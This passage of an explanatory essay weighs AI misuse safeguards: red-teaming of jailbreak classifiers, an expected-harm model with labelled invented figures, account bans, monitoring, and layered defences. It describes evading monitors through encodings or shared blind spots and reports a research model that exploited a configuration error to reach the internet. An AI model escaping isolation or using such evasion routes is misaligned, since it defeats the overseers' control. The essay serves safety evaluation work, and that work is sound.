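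Treating the hours as independent is also generous. The testers made about 198,000 attempts, or roughly 114 an hour, so many were probably small variations on each other. Someone with a new idea or better tools might succeed much sooner than average. The UK AI Security Institute later broke Constitutional Classifiers with an automated attack that took months to develop.

The failed attempts still show that the system stopped many skilled people who were being paid to succeed. They also suggest that an amateur working for a weekend would very probably fail, but they never showed that a well-funded team would fail too.

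### From testers' hours to expected harm

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) sketches one for an AI assistant. Its central claim is that, with the safeguards in place, the expected amount of large-scale harm stays below a threshold, even if some people can break them.

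The evidence starts with an experiment:

1. Experts on the threat write a representative set of harmful requests.
2. Testers try to get the requests answered. For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the hours spent.
3. The developer adjusts these curves for safeguards that it assessed separately, such as account bans, and extrapolates them into one smooth trendline.

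The trendline estimates how much an attacker gets for a given amount of effort. To turn that into expected harm, the developer also has to estimate how many people would try, how long they would persist, and how much damage they could do with the answers. In its 2025 principles for evaluating misuse safeguards, the UK AI Security Institute asks developers to start by stating what the safeguards have to achieve, before they collect evidence, and to plan how they will reassess the safeguards after release.

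A simplified calculation multiplies four numbers:

expected harm per year = N · s · q · H.

N is the number of people who try to break the safeguard in a year, and s is the share who persist long enough to succeed. Then q is the chance that a successful attacker causes harm they couldn't have caused without the model, and H is the size of that harm.

Suppose the company in the invented case uses the same kind of filter on two products, to block help with online fraud on one and help with pathogens on the other. The same bypass works on both and takes a typical attacker 40 hours to develop. Attackers give up after 10 hours on average, and their patience follows an exponential distribution, so the share who last 40 hours is e^(−40/10), or about 1.8%. The company will accept up to $1 million of expected harm a year from each product. These numbers and those in the table are invented.

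| | Fraud | Pathogens |
|---|---|---|
| People who try in a year (N) | 1,000 | 20 |
| Share who persist for 40 hours (s) | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Chance that success leads to extra harm (q) | 100% | 0.1% |
| Size of the harm (H) | $5,000 | $100 billion |
| Expected harm per year | about $92,000 | about $37 million |

The company can accept the bypass on the first product but not on the second, even though on average fewer than one person a year gets through the pathogen filter. To bring the second product under the limit, the company would have to increase the time the bypass takes from 40 hours to 76.

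The answer depends heavily on how long attackers persist. If people who want pathogens persist for 40 hours on average instead of 10, the share who succeed rises to 37% and the expected harm to about $740 million. The filter would then need to take 304 hours to break, up from 76. Red-teaming measures how hard the filter is to break, so it can't show how long attackers will keep trying.

Publication can matter even more. If someone posts the fraud bypass online and it then takes 10 minutes to use, 98% of attackers get through. If the company does nothing for a year, this would cause about $4.9 million of harm, well above the limit. If it fixes the filter within a week, the year's total is about $184,000. A safeguard that fails occasionally can therefore be good enough for fraud if the company notices and responds quickly, but for pathogens, even one week of failure could be catastrophic.

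The most uncertain number is usually q. The UK AI Security Institute asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those who used AI models as for those who had only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), about 54% of the AI group would have. But a feasible plan is only one step towards an attack, and the experiment doesn't show how many of these people could have carried out their plans in a laboratory.

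The value of q also falls when attackers can get the same help elsewhere. In the institute's 2025 assessment, openly downloadable models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. A filter on a closed model can't keep a capability from the public for much longer than that. The institute argues that the delay is still worth having and calls it an "adaptation buffer", during which governments and companies can prepare.

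### Bans, monitoring and layers

A real attacker may need more time than testers did, because the company can ban the attacker's accounts. Suppose developing the 40-hour bypass takes 200 attempts, the filter blocks half of them, and the company closes an account after ten blocked messages. An outsider would need ten accounts. If opening each account takes an hour, the bans raise the time needed from 40 hours to 50, and the expected harm from pathogens falls from about $37 million to $13 million, even though the filter is no more accurate.

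Account bans work only if new accounts are hard to get and the attacker has to practise on the company's service. An attacker who develops a bypass on a similar open model, then uses it once on the company's service, may never trigger a ban.

Monitoring across many requests exploits the fact that most serious projects need more than one answer. If a monitor notices only 5% of harmful exchanges, someone who needs 50 answers has a chance of

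1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

of being noticed at some point, provided that the monitor's mistakes are independent. The monitor can also consider evidence that no single message contains. OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for users involved in cyberattacks or biological weapons, and can combine information from several accounts, according to 日本時事新聞 (2026), in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, a Japanese news article. The weakness of this method is timing, because the company may identify the user only after the model has given the most dangerous answer.

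Developers often combine such measures in layers and hope that their strengths multiply. If each of three layers misses 10% of attacks, and their failures are independent, then only

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

of attacks get past all three. But suppose that 5% of attacks use some wording that none of the layers recognises. Each layer can still have an overall miss rate of 10%, yet slightly more than 5% of attacks now get through, about 50 times as many as the multiplication suggests. An attacker who discovers the shared blind spot will use it every time, which raises the figure to 100%.

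Layered safeguards can plausibly share blind spots. The UK AI Security Institute notes that an attacker may converse with a capable model in a language or encoding that a weaker monitor can't interpret. Adding a second weak monitor would hardly help. Layers that examine different things are less likely to fail together, and Anthropic's successor system provides some evidence for this. UNU reports that a probe of the model's internal activity and a small classifier that reads the text did better together than a larger, more compute-intensive classifier did alone. This suggests that the probe and the small classifier make different mistakes, though not that their mistakes are independent.

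Testers have to attack layers of safeguards in combination to find out how much protection the layers add. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun to use safeguard tests to estimate the remaining risk, taking into account how controls work together. Multiplying the results of separate tests would be easier, but it assumes that the layers fail independently, which is what the testers need to check.

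### Two decisions in late 2026

In a November 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his explanation that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Amodei also announced a separate six-week delay in training a new model. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no specific incident prompted the training delay.

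Even if nobody has found a new break, the same classifiers can be good enough for one model and too weak for the next, because a more capable model gives an attacker more useful help. In the invented pathogen case, a model that made q five times as high would also make the expected harm five times as high. The company would have to make the bypass take 16 hours longer to bring the expected harm back to its previous level. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that nobody can reduce the risk to zero but argues that the right choices can make it very small. That claim is about expected harm, so a universal jailbreak doesn't refute it.

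It is harder to judge whether Anthropic set the right threshold, because the quoted explanation gives the reasoning but not the required standard or the classifiers' test results.

OpenAI's decision concerned the evidence it requires before deploying a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, requires a model and its safeguards to pass a safety review before the model moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI had delayed GPT-6.1 Astra and other models that didn't yet meet its safety standards. OpenAI acknowledged that requiring stronger evidence slows releases. Under such a rule, a lack of evidence is a reason to wait, even if nobody has broken the safeguards.

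OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, treats safety cases as an aspiration and says that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. Its guidelines cover the risks of training a model, such as the model breaking out of its test environment, and not the misuse of a released product, so they don't provide the kind of estimate that Clymer and colleagues describe.

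The November document relies on four layers: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. An incident in September tested isolation and monitoring. A research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system noticed within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but the work continued for another two and a half hours. Monitoring caught the failure of isolation, but the response was too slow to have prevented harm if the model had been doing something dangerous. OpenAI has since built a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but a person or another system still has to give that order.

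OpenAI also restricts some capabilities of its released models to people it has vetted, through its Daybreak programme for cyber defence and its Rosalind programme for the life sciences. This reduces N, the number of attackers who have access to the most useful version of the model, though it doesn't make a jailbreak harder to find. Vetting is particularly valuable in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers often need the same help, so a filter strict enough to stop attackers would also stop many defenders.

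### Removing dangerous knowledge from the model

Filters, bans and vetting work only while the developer controls access to the model. When anyone can download the parameters, a developer can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data.

Prompting cannot draw out knowledge that a model never learned, so nearly all the attacks on refusals and filters are weak evidence against this class of safeguard. A relevant test would remove the model's refusals, measure what it can still do, and then measure how much extra training it takes to restore the missing skill.

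Hacking skill may be especially hard to remove, because a model can work out much of it from ordinary programming. The UK AI Security Institute reports early evidence that removing harmful data can prevent a model from learning harmful capabilities while preserving useful ones, but says it is unclear how precise and effective the method can be in practice.

### Is this reasoning too lenient or too strict?

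One objection is that the people who make these estimates have a financial interest in the result. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the AI industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was leading the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower pace. Karpf wrote in September, before Anthropic disclosed its pause, which Amodei counts among several costly delays. The pause shows that the company will sometimes give up revenue for safety, but its estimates could still be wrong when they favour a release.

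In the invented example, changing one guess about attackers' patience multiplied the expected harm by 20. A company that wanted to release the product could choose the convenient figure without saying anything demonstrably false. After release, the company can correct some of the inputs by counting the accounts it bans and recording how quickly people find new jailbreaks. But it can't learn the chance of a catastrophe this way, because years without one are compatible with a wide range of probabilities.

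Johnson reports that Anthropic has given independent evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, "employee-like access" to its models. These groups can check how the company tested its safeguards and whether it left out unfavourable results, but they can't observe how many people want to build a weapon any better than the company can.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes a related complaint that Amodei asserts more than he argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. A published safety case would at least let critics identify the number they dispute. Someone who thinks even one successful pathogen attack would be intolerable may also reject the whole method, since an expected value can look acceptable merely because the probability is small.

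Such reasoning arguably also makes companies too cautious. Herley's argument that no observation can show a security measure to be unnecessary applies here, so a company that adds a safeguard after every published break will never find a reason to remove it. The drawbacks of safeguards are easier to overlook than the risks. Anthropic's first practical version refused more harmless requests and made the models more expensive to run. Removing material about cyberattacks from a model's training would presumably also make it less useful to people who test their own systems for flaws.

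Expected harm can be an argument for fewer safeguards as well as for more. If openly available models already give the same help, a strict filter on a closed model prevents little harm and still turns away legitimate users. A company that decides by expected harm should then relax the filter, even if researchers have never managed to break it.
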